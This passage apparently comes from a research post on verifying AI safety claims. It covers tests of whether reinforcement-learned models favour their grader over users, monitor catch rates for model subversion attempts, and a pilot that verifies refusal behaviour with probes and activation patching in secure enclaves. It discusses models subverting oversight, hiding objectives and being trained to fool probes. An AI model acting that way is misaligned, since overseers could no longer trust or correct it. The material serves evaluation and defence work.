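2. Train a copy of each on invented documents describing what its grader likes and what some other authority, such as the user or the law, likes.
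3. See which of the two each copy tries to please, and whether this changes as the original training progressed.

Apollo Research reports that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. vigji tried Apollo's method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the method may not work as well on other models. Outsiders such as vigji can run this check only on models whose saved versions are public, which rules out closed frontier models.

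A lack of recorded attempts during internal use is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed one. Suppose a model made three independent attempts. Monitors that catch half of all attempts would miss all three about 13% of the time, rising to about 86% if they catch only 5% of attempts. Evaluators can estimate the catch rate by staging attempts, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, but an attempt staged by a person may be easier or harder to notice than a real one by a model.

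One objection to Apollo's approach is that it covers only subversion of the developer. All four claims could be true of a model that has a secret political loyalty but never interferes with its own oversight. The claim about internal use may also be too strict to establish. No sample of logs can show that a model never attempted subversion, and a single ambiguous incident would prevent the developer from making the claim. The developer could instead claim that attempts are rarer than a stated rate, which an evaluator could at least test.

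### A pilot that combines three kinds of internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu instead propose a six-part pilot in which a developer backs up a specific claim with evidence from inside the model and an outsider reproduces that evidence.

1. The developer claims that the model reliably behaves in a certain way in a certain context. Their example is refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier must be able to test the claim on examples that it keeps to itself.
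2. The developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence (described below), along with ordinary figures on how often the model refuses.
3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum results in advance. The two sides may agree on stricter ones but not looser ones.
4. The verifier reproduces the evidence inside a secure enclave, using code that the developer has published.
5. A fixed computing budget, such as one H100 GPU for a day, stops the work from growing and prevents the verifier from searching endlessly for a fault.
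6. The verifier publishes a report whether or not it could reproduce the evidence.

The first kind of evidence is a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal. The probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95.

The second comes from activation patching. The verifier runs the model on a dangerous request that it refuses and a harmless one that it answers. The verifier then reruns the dangerous request, replacing the activations at one point in the network with those from the harmless run. If the model stops refusing, that part of the network helps cause the refusal. Disabling the parts the developer identifies must reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.

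The third compares the model before and after safety training. The probe's signal, or the parts of the network that cause refusals, should be stronger afterwards, which would suggest that the training produced the behaviour.

The evaluator wouldn't need a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on a model but can't copy its parameters. A secure enclave could provide roughly this. The paper also mentions attribution patching, a variant of activation patching that takes less compute and doesn't need full access to the model.

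The pilot's biggest weakness is that it can't test for hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu want internal evidence mainly because behavioural tests can't rule out such objectives. But the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can test on a set of examples, and nobody knows which examples would reveal an unknown goal. Even if the pilot showed that a model refused to help with weapons for the right reasons, the model could still have a hidden goal unrelated to weapons.

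The minimum results also need revision. The 0.95 figure comes from research on deception probes, but the example is about refusals. The comparison before and after training only has to show some increase, which random variation alone would produce about half the time if safety training had no effect.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence might look rigorous without being any more reliable than behavioural tests. A probe can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. A developer might also train its model to produce the activations that the probe detects, even if they play no part in the model's real decisions. Seth and Sankarapu respond by requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree, since it is harder to fake results on three methods than on one. That helps if the methods would fail for different reasons. But here the developer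 chooses the evidence and writes the code for all three, so one bad choice of examples could distort all the results.

They think probes and small-scale patching are already practical in enclaves for models with 7–70 billion parameters, but that full patching on models above about 405 billion isn't. Simply running a large model in an enclave now looks easier than they suggest, since engineers have run a 229-billion-parameter model on four protected GPUs with little loss of speed. Patching still takes a lot of compute because the verifier has to run the model again for every place it tests. In a model with 100 layers, testing each layer at 50 positions in the text would take 5,000 runs for a single pair of prompts. The suggested budget of one GPU for a day is also small for a large model. At one byte per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model would need at least six H100s, which would use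 up that budget within four hours.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, for example, the three kinds of evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing an aligned model from a sophisticated misaligned one. Researchers could test this now with another auditing game, as long as it included benign models.

### What an enclave or a proof could check

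Both proposals combine calculations that a machine can verify with judgements that it can't.

| Part of the evidence | What an enclave could establish | What still needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Probe result | This probe got this score on this model and these examples | Whether the examples resemble the behaviour that matters |
| Activation patching | This change to the model reduced refusals by this much | Whether other parts of the network can cause the same behaviour |
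| Comparison before and after training | Both models match commitments that the developer made earlier | Whether the change is evidence of a safer model |
| Training incentives | The sampled tasks came from a committed set, and a program scored them as stated | Whether a reward would encourage subversion |
| Internal use | A monitor read every log in a committed set | Whether the set is complete and what an odd incident means |
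| Detectability | The monitor caught this share of the staged attempts | Whether real attempts would resemble them |

The developer would have to make its commitments during training. If it waited until an audit, it could leave out a version of the model that looked bad. Even if it committed on time, matching two versions to their commitments wouldn't prove that the stated training turned one into the other.

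A zero-knowledge proof could in principle also cover a probe result, because the probe adds only one small calculation to what a system like FlashProve already proves. Patching would need a new proof system, since it changes the model's calculation partway through. An enclave has the advantage of letting the verifier keep the probe secret, because a developer that knew exactly what the probe measured could train the model to avoid triggering the probe.

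Neither method can show that a set of records is complete. If Anthropic had committed to the transcripts it knew about in July 2026 and scanned them in an enclave, the attestation would have been valid, but the fourth cybersecurity incident would still have been missing from the records.
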